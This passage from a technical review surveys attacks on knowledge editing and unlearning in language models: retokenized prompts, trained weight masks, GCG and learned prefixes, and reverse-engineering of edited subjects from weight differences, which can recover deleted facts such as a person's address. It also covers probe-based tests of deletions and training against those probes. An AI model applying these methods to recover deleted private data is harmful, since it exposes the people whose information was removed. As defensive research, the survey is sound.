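Researchers split each prompt into tokens in 30 random ways, testing five models, six datasets and six editing or unlearning methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, the models gave the old answer for 38.6% of the splits. The rate ranged from 20% to 59% across the combinations of model, dataset and method.

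These rates need a baseline, because unedited models also often fail on unusual splits. On questions about real authors, Llama-3-8B gave the right answer for 70.1% of the splits before any edit. After a MEMIT edit, it still gave that answer for 43.8%, so the edit reduced the number of successful splits by only about three eighths. It gave the new answer for 29.7% and neither answer for 26.5%. LTU, the only one of the six methods designed purely for unlearning, did worse, and the model still gave the old answer for 57.1% of the splits.

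A real attacker doesn't know the old answer and has to pick it out of a mixture of outputs. The researchers' attack, Toketive, favours splits that leave the hidden state at the subject's last token fairly close to its usual value. It discards every output that contains the new answer and counts how often each of the others appears. The old answer was the most frequent of these for 60.9% of the facts and among the five most frequent for 74.5%. With random splits, these rates were 30.7% and 36.9%. Toketive needs no training and no access to the original model.

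The 74.5% success rate is for an attack budget of B = 5, whereas Patil and colleagues recovered up to 38% of facts at B = 20 after a standard deletion. The models, facts and editing methods differ, so this doesn't show that retokenizing is the stronger attack. Most of the edits in the newer study also inserted a false answer, and on CounterFact that kind of edit had left the true answer in GPT-J's middle layers almost untouched. Lucky guesses probably account for some of Toketive's successes, but a 60.9% success rate with a single guess is high for guessing alone.

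### The cost of covering more tokenizations

A developer could try to block this attack by editing the other splits as well. Baser and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B by applying MEMIT, searching for a split that still returned the old answer, applying MEMIT to that split too, and repeating. They measured the side effects as changes in the log-probability of the right answers to closely related questions. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model:

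| Method | Splits that return the old answer | Side effects relative to MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 32% | 1.0× |
| Adaptive MEMIT, two iterations | 14% | 3.3× |
| Adaptive MEMIT, three iterations | 9% | 6.7× |
| Adaptive MEMIT, four iterations | 4% | 8.6× |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2× |

Each iteration made the attack less successful but did more damage. Fine-tuning did better than three iterations of MEMIT on both measures, so a developer who needs this protection may gain little from editing the splits one by one. The researchers chose pairs of facts with very similar hidden states, which makes side effects especially likely, so the increase in damage may be smaller for an average fact.

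### One mask that reverses many edits

Other attacks keep the prompt unchanged and remove part of the edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. If they do, removing those weights should reverse even edits that nobody has examined individually.

The researchers made 3,000 separate ROME edits, each replacing a true answer from CounterFact with a false one. They then trained one mask $K$, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the edited matrix $\hat{W}$. Multiplying the two grids entry by entry keeps some of the edited weights and sets the rest to zero. The mask minimizes

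$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\; s - s_{\max}) + \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P(o) + \log P(o_*)\big)$$

where $o$ is the old answer and $o_*$ the new one. The first term measures how far the masked model's outputs are from the original model's. The second penalizes the mask if the share $s$ of weights it removes exceeds a limit, here 10%. The third requires the masked model to prefer the old answer to the new one by a margin $\delta$. For MEMIT, the researchers made 1,000 edits in one batch and masked only one of the edited layers.

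They tested each mask on edits that had played no part in training it:

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer preferred to new | Same top prediction as original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
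| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME masks also worked on ten relations absent from their training data, with success rates of 77% on GPT2-XL and 59% on Llama.

Holmov and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure how much the attention and MLP parts of each layer add to an answer's score. In GPT2-XL, the layer edited with ROME contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the old one before the edit. Later attention layers also contributed far more than usual, while later MLP layers behaved much the same for the old and new answers. Applying the mask removed the extra contribution from the attention layers and left the later MLP layers mostly unchanged.

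From this they infer that ROME and MEMIT leave the original fact in place and write such a strong signal into the residual stream that later attention layers concentrate on that signal, so the model doesn't output the old answer. As further evidence, they report that applying the mask while making new ROME edits lowered the success rate of those edits from 98% to 38%.

### Did the fact survive, or only the preference?

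The reversal rates of 68 to 82% measure how often the masked model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. An edit counts as reversed even if the model gives "Spain" a probability of only 0.2% and "Portugal" 0.1%. A model with no information about the Alhambra would also sometimes give the true answer a higher probability, perhaps more than half the time if true answers tend to be more common words than their false replacements.

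The match with the original model's top prediction, at 60 to 78%, is stronger evidence, because that token has to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. But the original model's top prediction isn't always the true answer. Before editing, GPT2-XL gave the true answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so in many cases its top prediction may have been a different answer, and restoring that wouldn't recover the fact.

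A comparison with simpler methods helps show where the old answer comes from. Holmov and colleagues reversed over 90% of edits by zeroing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most. Zeroing a weight removes its original value along with the change, so the old answer's return probably doesn't depend on those particular weights. When they instead selected the largest edited weights, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values did. If the old answer came mainly from the edited layer, restoring the original values should work better. These results fit the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that many layers can store the same fact. They also fit the less interesting possibility that the model makes a plausible guess once the edit's signal is removed.

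The drop from 98% to 38% is hard to interpret without a control. Disabling a tenth of a layer might interfere with any edit to that layer, and a random mask of the same size would show by how much. Even if ROME does need those particular weights, we would learn how it inserts the new answer but still not know what happens to the old one.

So the study gives good evidence that a model can often still produce the old answer after ROME or MEMIT replaces it. The evidence that attention is the mechanism is weaker, since the surge in attention could be a result of the new answer's strong signal or the reason the model outputs that answer. The study provides little evidence about erasures, because every edit in it inserted a new answer. ROME raised the new answer's average probability on GPT2-XL to 87%, so the mask had a strong signal to remove. An edit that only makes "Spain" less likely may not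 produce such a signal.

Retokenizing avoids some of these problems because the attacker changes no weights, trains nothing, and doesn't include the old answer in the prompt. When the model still names Orwell, the name must come from information left in the edited weights, apart from the occasional lucky guess. For replacement edits, this is the clearest evidence of suppression among these studies.

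### Prompts that contain the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, describe edited models that return to the old answer when certain text precedes the question. For example, they edited a model to say that Tim Cook works for the BBC, then wrote "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by". They also tried a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer and a question such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

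On Llama-3-8B, the Wikipedia summaries brought back the old answer in 55% of the CounterFact cases edited with ROME, 53% of those edited with MEMIT and 73% of those edited with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit was the most resistant of the six methods to retokenizing, so resistance to one attack does not guarantee resistance to another.

Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (which trains a second network to propose weight changes) had already reverted to the old answer. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing methods on difficult cases, but they don't show how often edits fail in general. If most edits don't revert, the rates would be much lower on a random sample of edits.

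All three kinds of text contain the old answer, so an attacker who doesn't know it can't write them directly. The attack is more relevant to someone checking a deletion, such as the person whose address was deleted. Even then, a success doesn't prove the fact survived, because language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared. A model might answer "Apple" after ten repetitions of "Apple" even if it retains nothing about Tim Cook. A fair control would repeat a wrong company and count how often the model names it.

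The same doubt applies to the study's explanation of how the old answer returns. Using the logit lens at the last token, Xie and colleagues found attention heads in later layers that strongly favoured the old answer. When they switched off the most prominent heads in the ROME-edited Llama, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. These heads help bring the old answer back, though most of its probability remained without them. They may be retrieving the fact from the model or copying the word from the start of the prompt.

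A small extension of the study comes closer to deletion by training Llama-3.2-3B to forget information about well-known subjects. The researchers then used GCG to find added text that made the model answer anyway. They again identified attention heads that favoured the old answer, and removing the most important components of those heads' outputs lowered the answer's probability from 54% to 29%. The test used only 50 examples, all chosen because the attack had worked, so it shows that similar heads can be involved in failed unlearning but does not measure how common such failures are.

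### Reversing an edit without knowing the answer

Training a mask or a similar tool requires examples with known answers, which an attacker can produce by practising on other facts.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, took this approach without changing the weights. Their method, MEMENTO, adds a trained prefix of sixteen vectors to the start of a prompt. They trained the prefix on 1,000 edited facts to make the old answer more likely than the new one and to match the original model's predictions. Across three models (GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B) and five editing methods, it restored the original model's top prediction for 80.07% of the edited facts it had not been trained on. Holmov and colleagues' mask restored about 73% in the same comparison.

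These vectors don't correspond to any text, so using them requires control over the model's inputs. A second version of MEMENTO, which searches for a prefix made of real tokens, recovered 49.0%. Finding the prefix requires the weights, but anyone can then type it into an ordinary text box.

Prefixes of this kind also raised the share of facts that unedited models recalled, by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting. Some of MEMENTO's success on edited models may therefore come from improving recall in general, which would not be specific evidence about how editing works. If the recovered fact is someone's address, the harm to that person's privacy is the same either way.

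Edits can also be reversed using the edited weights alone. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* found that edits are concentrated in the dominant singular components of the edited matrix, the few rank-one pieces that contribute most to it, and that removing those pieces moves the model back towards its original answers. This undoes every edit at once. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made the reversal selective by learning which entries within those pieces to shrink for a chosen fact. Their method needs the fact's subject and relation, but not the old answer or the original model.

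On GPT2-XL edited with ROME, the selectively reversed model still agreed with the edited one on 74% of the edits it was supposed to leave alone, compared with 21% when the researchers removed the dominant pieces entirely. Jiang and colleagues note that edits can be separated this way only when there aren't too many of them. They aimed to repair maliciously edited models, but the same procedure would help someone undo a single deletion.

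### Reading the edited subjects from the weight difference

An edit can also give away which facts a developer wanted to hide. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, showed how to find the subjects by comparing a model's weights before and after editing. The reason is clearest for ROME, whose update is $\Delta = \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. Multiplying it by $C$ gives

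$$\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^T$$

so every row of the result is a multiple of the subject's key. In the toy example,

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & -1.6 \\ 0.8 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 & -1.6 \\ 3.2 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows are multiples of (1, 1), the Alhambra's key. An attacker can run the original model on a list of possible subjects and check which subject's key has the same direction.

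With a batch of MEMIT edits, the rows are mixtures of all the edited subjects' keys. The attack then has three stages:

1. The number of independent rows in the update gives the number of edits. The attacker works out which directions the rows cover and picks the candidate subjects whose keys lie most nearly within them.
2. For each subject, the attacker tries a list of possible prompts, such as "{} lives in", and looks for those where the edited model has become much more certain of its answer than the original was.
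3. The attacker puts these prompts to the original model, which still gives the old answer.

The first stage found between 93% and 100% of the subjects in GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for batches of 10 to 100 edits. The later stages were less reliable. With 100 CounterFact edits made by MEMIT, the whole attack recovered 32 to 35% of the original outputs with one guess and 74 to 81% with twenty. On zsRE, it recovered 42 to 65% with twenty guesses.

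The attacker must have both versions of the weights, know the editing method and its settings, and have lists of candidates that include the right subjects and prompts. They also need $C$, but can estimate it well enough from about 100 text samples. The attack gets the old answer from the original model, so it doesn't show that the edited model still contains that answer.

Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, which mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update without changing its effect on the real subjects. With 100 MEMIT edits on Llama-3-8B and no defence, the attack ranked the real subjects 51st on average, which is close to the best possible average for a hundred subjects. A fairly strong mixture of decoys moved them to 394th on average, and 96% of the edits still worked. A stronger mixture reduced the success rate of AlphaEdit's edits to 46%. Adding more decoys also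 made the model less reliable about the decoy subjects.

### What this means for layered objectives

All of the edits in the tokenization and mask studies targeted the model's output, so the results are only indirect evidence about deletions that also clear the answer from the middle layers.

Retokenizing looks like the more serious threat to such a deletion. A ROME edit with the Max-Entropy objective still depends on a key computed from the standard tokens. If splitting the prompt into different tokens shifts the key, the layer applies less of the correction, and "Spain" may reappear in the middle layers as well as at the output. Rewording the end of a prompt leaves the key unchanged, so a deletion could withstand rewording but fail against retokenizing. A developer could check by splitting the prompt for each deleted fact in a few dozen random ways and applying the logit lens to every version,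 on both the original and the edited model.

The effect of a mask is harder to predict, because the training objective of Holmov and colleagues compares the old answer with a new one, and a Max-Entropy edit doesn't insert a new answer. An attacker could instead train the mask to make old answers more likely, but nobody appears to have tested whether Max-Entropy edits rely on shared weights.

The weight difference is a more direct concern because the algebra is the same for any ROME edit. A layered objective changes the new value, which affects only $\Lambda$, so the rows of $\Delta C$ remain multiples of the subject's key. If a company publishes a model and later publishes a copy with a person's address deleted, anyone who kept the first version may be able to identify that person and then prompt the first version for the address.

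## Testing with trained probes, and training against them

A deletion can hide an answer from the logit lens without removing it, by leaving it in a form that the output matrix can't decode. A trained probe can learn from examples to decode this form. Researchers have used probes to test deletions and, more recently, have trained models during unlearning to make the probes fail.

### What a probe can read and the lens can't

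The toy output matrix from earlier has the rows (2, 0) for "Spain", (1, 1) for "Italy" and (0, 2) for "unknown". Suppose an edited model ends with the hidden state (1, 5) when the true answer is Spain and (2, 6) when it is Italy. The scores are 2, 6 and 10 for the first state and 4, 8 and 12 for the second. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the lens gives the same probabilities for both states, including 98% for "unknown" and 0.03% for "Spain". But the two numbers in the hidden state add up to 6 for Spain and 8 for Italy, and a probe can learn this difference from a few examples.

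*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* offers a partial remedy, a learned correction for each layer that is applied before the output matrix. The ordinary lens is the special case with no correction. On a small version of BLOOM, the corrected lens predicted text much better than the ordinary lens. But it learns from ordinary text, so it isn't trained to find a deleted answer.

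A probe's output format also matters. Li and colleagues tested RMU with linear probes that chose among the options of a multiple-choice question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that a model can pass this test too easily, because unlearning only has to disturb the ranking of a few options at one position. The hidden states may still contain enough information for a probe to write out the whole answer. The paper's own probes are also linear, but they can generate text because they choose from the entire vocabulary at every step.

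This is not a strictly stronger measure of leakage than classification, though the researchers call it one. In the basketball experiment described earlier, one model never named the right sport when asked directly but usually picked it from a list, so a careful tester would use both formats.

### How an answer can stay in the hidden state but not reach the output

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version of the toy example. Let $E$ be the output matrix and $v$ a direction of length 1 in the final hidden state. Moving the state one unit along $v$ changes the score of token $i$ by $(Ev)_i$. If all the scores change by the same amount, softmax cancels the change. The theorem uses the largest deviation from such a common shift:

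$$\Delta(v) = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\big|(Ev)_i - \lambda\big|$$

In the toy model, moving along (1, 0) changes the scores by 2, 1 and 0. The best common shift $\lambda$ is 1, so $\Delta$ is also 1. Moving along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes all three scores equally, so $\Delta$ is 0.

Now suppose that the hidden state's position along $v$ depends on the true answer $S$. The position is $\mu_S + \zeta$, where $\mu_S$ is the average for that answer and $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$. If $\Delta(v) \le \varepsilon$, then

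$$I(S; h) \ge \tfrac12 \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $Z$ is the model's next token and $C$ is the preceding text. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, which equals its variance when $\mu_S$ is normally distributed.

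If $\mu_S$ is normal with variance 15, the noise has variance 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hidden state carries at least $\tfrac12\log_2 16 = 2$ bits about the answer. The output carries at most 0.0001 × 15 = 0.0015 nats, or about 0.002 bits.

The bound on the hidden state comes from measuring only its position along $v$. For the output, changing the answer from $s$ to $s'$ shifts every score by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon|\mu_s - \mu_{s'}|$. Softmax cancels the common shift, so the KL divergence between the two output distributions is at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2(\mu_s - \mu_{s'})^2$. Averaging over pairs of answers gives $\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$.

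The theorem fits real deletions less well than it fits the toy example. A variable with finitely many values, such as a country, has zero entropy power, so the bound on the hidden state guarantees nothing. The hidden state can still contain information about the country. If the average positions for Spain and Italy are four standard deviations of noise apart, a probe can distinguish them 98% of the time.

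To get a meaningful bound, the theorem also assumes noise that is independent of the text, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. A transformer computes the same hidden state every time it reads the same text, so once $C$ is fixed, the output can't carry any further information about $S$. $I(S; Z \mid C)$ is therefore zero even for an unedited model that always answers "Spain".

Even if these problems were fixed, the theorem would show only that hidden leakage is possible. It wouldn't show that unlearning methods cause it, or that a real output matrix has a suitable direction, meaning one that shifts tens of thousands of scores almost equally. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* gives an example from classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. Adjusting only the final classification step reduced accuracy on the unwanted categories to a negligible level but left the features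 before that step unchanged. In networks altered by existing unlearning methods, simple linear probes recovered nearly the original accuracy.

### Probes that write out the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such leakage in language models by training one probe for each layer of each unlearned model. Each probe started as a copy of the model's output matrix, so before training it worked much like the logit lens. They then trained it to produce the right answers to 80% of the forget set from that layer's hidden states, leaving the unlearned model itself unchanged, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Training stopped when the probe no longer improved, or after 50 passes through the data.

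They used three benchmarks, including MUSE-News, which tests whether a model can forget a set of BBC news articles:

| Benchmark | Model | What the probe had to write | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | Answers to 400 questions about 20 invented authors | A second model checked whether the reply implied the right answer |
| MUSE-News | Llama-2-7B | Continuations of 100 articles and short answers to 100 questions | Words shared with the true text |
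| WMDP, biology | Zephyr-7B | Free-text answers to former multiple-choice questions | A language model graded the leak from 1 to 4 |

On TOFU, the probes recovered more of the deleted information than the model's own answers revealed, for nearly every method. On MUSE-News, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the articles, but probes at several layers recovered a substantial amount of the text. For the short answers, the probes beat the models' own output only in the final layers. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, Llama-2 answered 2004, 2001 and 2000 after three different unlearning methods, while a probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, for all three.

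The WMDP results show that the choice of probe can matter a lot. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2% compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods, but it leaked substantially more than they did when a probe had to write the answer. This may be because a probe, unlike the lens, can learn to compensate for the large vector RMU adds to the hidden states.

These experiments show that a trained probe can produce answers that the model itself does not, but it is less clear where the probe gets them. For Llama-3.2-1B, a copy of the output matrix has about 260 million weights, and training can store new information in them. The researchers describe splitting the data by question rather than by author, so a probe may have trained on other questions about the same people. A training question that mentions an author's childhood in Chile could help the probe answer a test question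 about that author's birthplace. On MUSE-News, any fluent continuation of a news story shares some words with the real continuation.

The researchers probed the original model, which gives the scores before unlearning. They don't report the same probes on a model that never learned the facts, so we can't tell how far the scores would fall after a perfect deletion.

### What a probe's score has to beat

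In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how much a probe learns by itself, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarizes. The tester gives each word a random label and trains a second, identical probe to predict these labels. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's. If the original scores 90% on the real task and the second scores 75% on the random one, most of the original's apparent success could come from memorizing words.

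The control reveals memorization only if the test repeats words from the training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can then score well on random labels by remembering each word's label. The study ruled this out for some of its tasks by testing on word sequences that never occurred in training. For a set of deleted facts, the equivalent would be to split the data by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets.

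Another control is a model with random weights. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on an untrained model scored 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks that involved comparing numbers. The probes probably learned a value for each number, because the same numbers appeared in training and test pairs. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on these tasks, so the shuffled-label control alone would not have revealed the problem.

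*Suppression is not Deletion* tested four unlearning methods meant to make code-writing models forget outdated library functions. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes distinguished outdated from current usage as well as they did in the original model. This may reflect surviving knowledge, but the probes might also have learned to recognize the function names. An untrained model is a useful comparison here because it has no knowledge of the functions.

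The best comparison for deletion is a model that learned everything except the deleted facts. Kim and colleagues' oracle, for example, predicted 61% of answer tokens without having seen the authors. Without the oracle, a tester might have counted those tokens as leaks.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, built such a model into their test, which needs no trained probe. They feed the original model a question and its answer, replace its hidden states at one layer with those of another model, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Only the states from which the model predicts the answer's tokens are replaced. They do this once with a model that never learned the fact and once with the unlearned model. For each layer, the share of the knowledge that unlearning erased is

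$$\frac{\text{fall with the unlearned model's states}}{\text{fall with the never-taught model's states}}$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and those above 1 as 1. The score for a fact is the average over layers, weighted by the denominator. They leave out layers where even the never-taught model's states hardly matter.

The table shows part of the result for one fact, the phrase "historical fiction", in a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to prefer "I don't know". The last column applies the same comparison to the logit lens:

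| Layer | Fall, never-taught model | Fall, unlearned model | Erased, by patching | Erased, by the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 11% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 11% | 100% |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 23% | 100% |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 25% | 25% |

Across all the layers that counted, the erased share was 80% when measured with the lens and 21% when measured with patching. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in how the middle layers encode the answer. The output matrix can't decode the new encoding directly, but the later layers of the original model can still process it.

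The comparison used 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that hadn't. Given one random model from each group, patching ranks the pair correctly 97% of the time, the lens 93%, and CKA, a common measure of the similarity between two models' hidden states, only 65%. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning hardly changed the direction of hidden states in the first two-thirds of the layers, and inferred that the knowledge was largely intact. The inference may well be right, but CKA's low score is a reason for caution, since similar hidden states don't prove that the knowledge remains.

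A developer who doesn't have a model that was never taught the facts can still use the unlearned model's half of the test. Across 150 unlearned models, that half gave almost the same ranking as the full score (a correlation of 0.994). It can show which of two deletions is more thorough, but not whether either is close to complete. The test also misses information carried by the subject's own tokens, because it replaces hidden states only where the model predicts the answer.

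### PARS: training the model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned their probes into a training method, PARS. It builds on NPO, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely than they were before unlearning. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\sum_{\ell \in L_p}\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

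where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary prediction loss on text to retain. $L_p$ is the set of layers with probes, and $\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}_p$ is the loss of the probe at layer $\ell$ when it tries to predict the unwanted text. The probes $\phi^*(\theta)$ are the best ones for the current model. A probe that predicts the text well has a low loss, so the minus sign pushes the model to raise it. As the model changes, the probes have to adapt.

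An earlier method, PRISM, from *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), also trains against a probe, but its probe classifies hidden states as harmful or safe. PRISM pushes harmful states into the region that the probe classifies as safe. A state could move into that region and still contain the answer, so Reisizadeh and colleagues prefer probes trained to generate the text.

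PARS used probes at layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of Llama-3.2-1B for TOFU, and at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B for MUSE-News. This added about two hours of training time on each benchmark and required 50% more GPU memory on TOFU and 15% more on MUSE-News.

The results for TOFU follow. "One of 64" is how often at least one of 64 sampled replies contained the answer, and "relearning" means 75 further training steps on part of the forget set. The GCG column gives the overlap with the right answer under a GCG attack. Only the last column should be high:

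| TOFU | Forgotten authors: correct | One of 64 | After relearning | GCG | Retained authors: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7% | 84.3% | – | 0.306 | 30.9% |
| Gradient difference | 22.4% | 80.5% | 31.9% | 0.260 | 35.0% |
| NPO | 18.6% | 75.9% | 20.4% | 0.219 | 29.6% |
| SimNPO | 15.6% | 76.4% | 22.4% | 0.237 | 32.2% |
| RMU | 17.4% | 96.7% | 26.4% | 0.241 | 35.4% |
| PARS | 13.0% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 0.198 | 34.7% |

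According to the paper's introduction, PARS achieved perfect forgetting on TOFU and reduced the 64-sample leak rate by 82.7%. But the paper's table shows that the model still answered 13.0% of the questions correctly, and that the leak rate fell from 84.3% to 73.7%, a reduction of 13%. PARS was the best method before relearning but tied with NPO afterwards, because relearning restored 7.4 points with PARS and 1.8 with NPO.

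PARS also scored −104.6 on Min-K%++, a test that uses token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. The original model and all the other methods scored between −1.8 and −6.3. The researchers treat lower as better, but a model never trained on text about these authors would presumably score much closer to the others. Anyone who ran the test could suspect that someone had tampered with the model. The objective may encourage such an extreme score, since it rewards the highest possible probe loss instead of the loss expected from a model without that training.

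For MUSE-News, "articles" measures how closely the model reproduces the text, and "questions" how many of the right words appear in its short answers. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, and SURE is a method designed to survive rounding of the weights:

| MUSE-News | Articles | Articles after relearning | Questions | Questions after relearning | Best of 64 | Retained questions | GCG |
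|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 96.4 | 55.2 | 0.175 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 93.2 | 42.0 | 0.170 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 | 41.8 | 0.113 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 92.0 | 40.3 | 0.109 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 | 88.7 | 40.7 | 0.112 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 42.6 | 0.096 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 | 41.7 | 0.093 |

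The paper claims that PARS reduced the scores after relearning by 61% on articles and 19% on questions relative to SAM, but the table gives reductions of 35% (from 41.3 to 26.8) and 10% (from 50.1 to 45.3). The improvement on articles is still large, and PARS did best on every attack in the table. But forgetting was far from complete with or without PARS. The PARS model scored 40.1 on the questions it should have forgotten and 41.7 on those it should have retained.

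PARS has not been tested with a probe very different from the ones it was trained against. On MUSE-News, the researchers used newly trained probes of the same kind. For the question about the stag party, the probe at layer 28 produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" for the PARS model, but layer 28 is one of the four layers where PARS was trained against a probe. The researchers didn't try a nonlinear or multiple-choice probe, and they didn't run PARS on WMDP, where the choice of probe had mattered most for RMU. PARS did somewhat better than the alternatives against sampling, GCG and relearning, but these are different kinds of attack. A patching test like the one Lee and colleagues designed would be a good next step, since TOFU already supplies a model that was never taught the facts.

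### Removing the direction a probe reads

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested their method against other kinds of probe. Their probes are meant to detect whether a model has memorized a piece of text, not to recover an answer.

In the first experiment, a transformer with 810,496 weights memorized the sentence "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492". Changing the value matrix of one attention head lowered the probability of the secret from 1 to 0.0000035, without making the model worse at predicting other text. A linear probe still distinguished the secret from other text perfectly after this change, and also after NPO, SimNPO, RMU and training to refuse, although RMU had ruined the model.

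A later version of the paper acknowledges that this perfect score was inevitable, because a model with one secret provides only one memorized example. For a fairer test, Rupa and Andy trained a second model on nine secrets and nine control texts, and tested the probe on texts it had not been trained on. After MEMIT reduced the probability of the secrets from 98% to 0.008%, the probe was still 100% accurate.

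They also made a never-taught model, which had the same architecture but no fixed endings to memorize. They then trained the model that had memorized the secrets to imitate the never-taught model's outputs. The secrets almost disappeared from the imitator's output, but at layer 3 of 4, the probe's accuracy was 92% on the imitator and 59% on the never-taught model. This comparison is much better evidence than the perfect scores, because it shows how the probe performs when there are no secrets to find.

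The same approach worked on ordinary models. In Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, the probe distinguished memorized passages from paraphrases better than it distinguished two sets of paraphrases. Averaged over the layers, the advantage was 35, 19 and 30 percentage points respectively. The probe also had an advantage in a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, but mostly in the early layers, and it was gone by the last one. Each model was tested on only five to eight passages, many of them software licences. In a larger test with 30 passages from Pythia's training data, the advantage was 41 points at the best layer.

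A probe may detect information that has little to do with recall. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states at one layer of Pythia-70M eliminated the probe's advantage at that layer but barely reduced the model's recall of the passages. So hiding text from a probe doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer recall it.

Probe-geometry alignment (PGA) trains a model to close the gap that the probe uses. Let $\hat{w}_d$ be the probe's direction at layer $d$, and let $h_d(s_i)$ and $h_d(c_i)$ be the hidden states for a memorized text and its control. The objective is

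$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\sum_d\sum_i \Big(\hat{w}_d \cdot \big[h_d(s_i) - h_d(c_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the prediction loss on ordinary text. The researchers retrain the probe at intervals to update its direction. The penalty affects only one direction per layer, so it leaves most of the hidden state free.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that alignment pushed the probe's accuracy below 50%, and presented this as stronger erasure than chance. But an attacker can simply reverse the answers of a probe that is usually wrong. The later version reports both figures:

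| Model | Layer | Probe accuracy after alignment | Accuracy with answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny model with nine secrets | 4 | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium (variant without training) | 21 | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 and 28 | 41.7% | 58.3% |

In the first three models, most of the signal remained but was reversed. The result for Mistral is consistent with guessing, because a probe that guesses at random averages 66% on seven examples when scored on the better of the two readings. However, the probe still reached 88% at another layer of Mistral.

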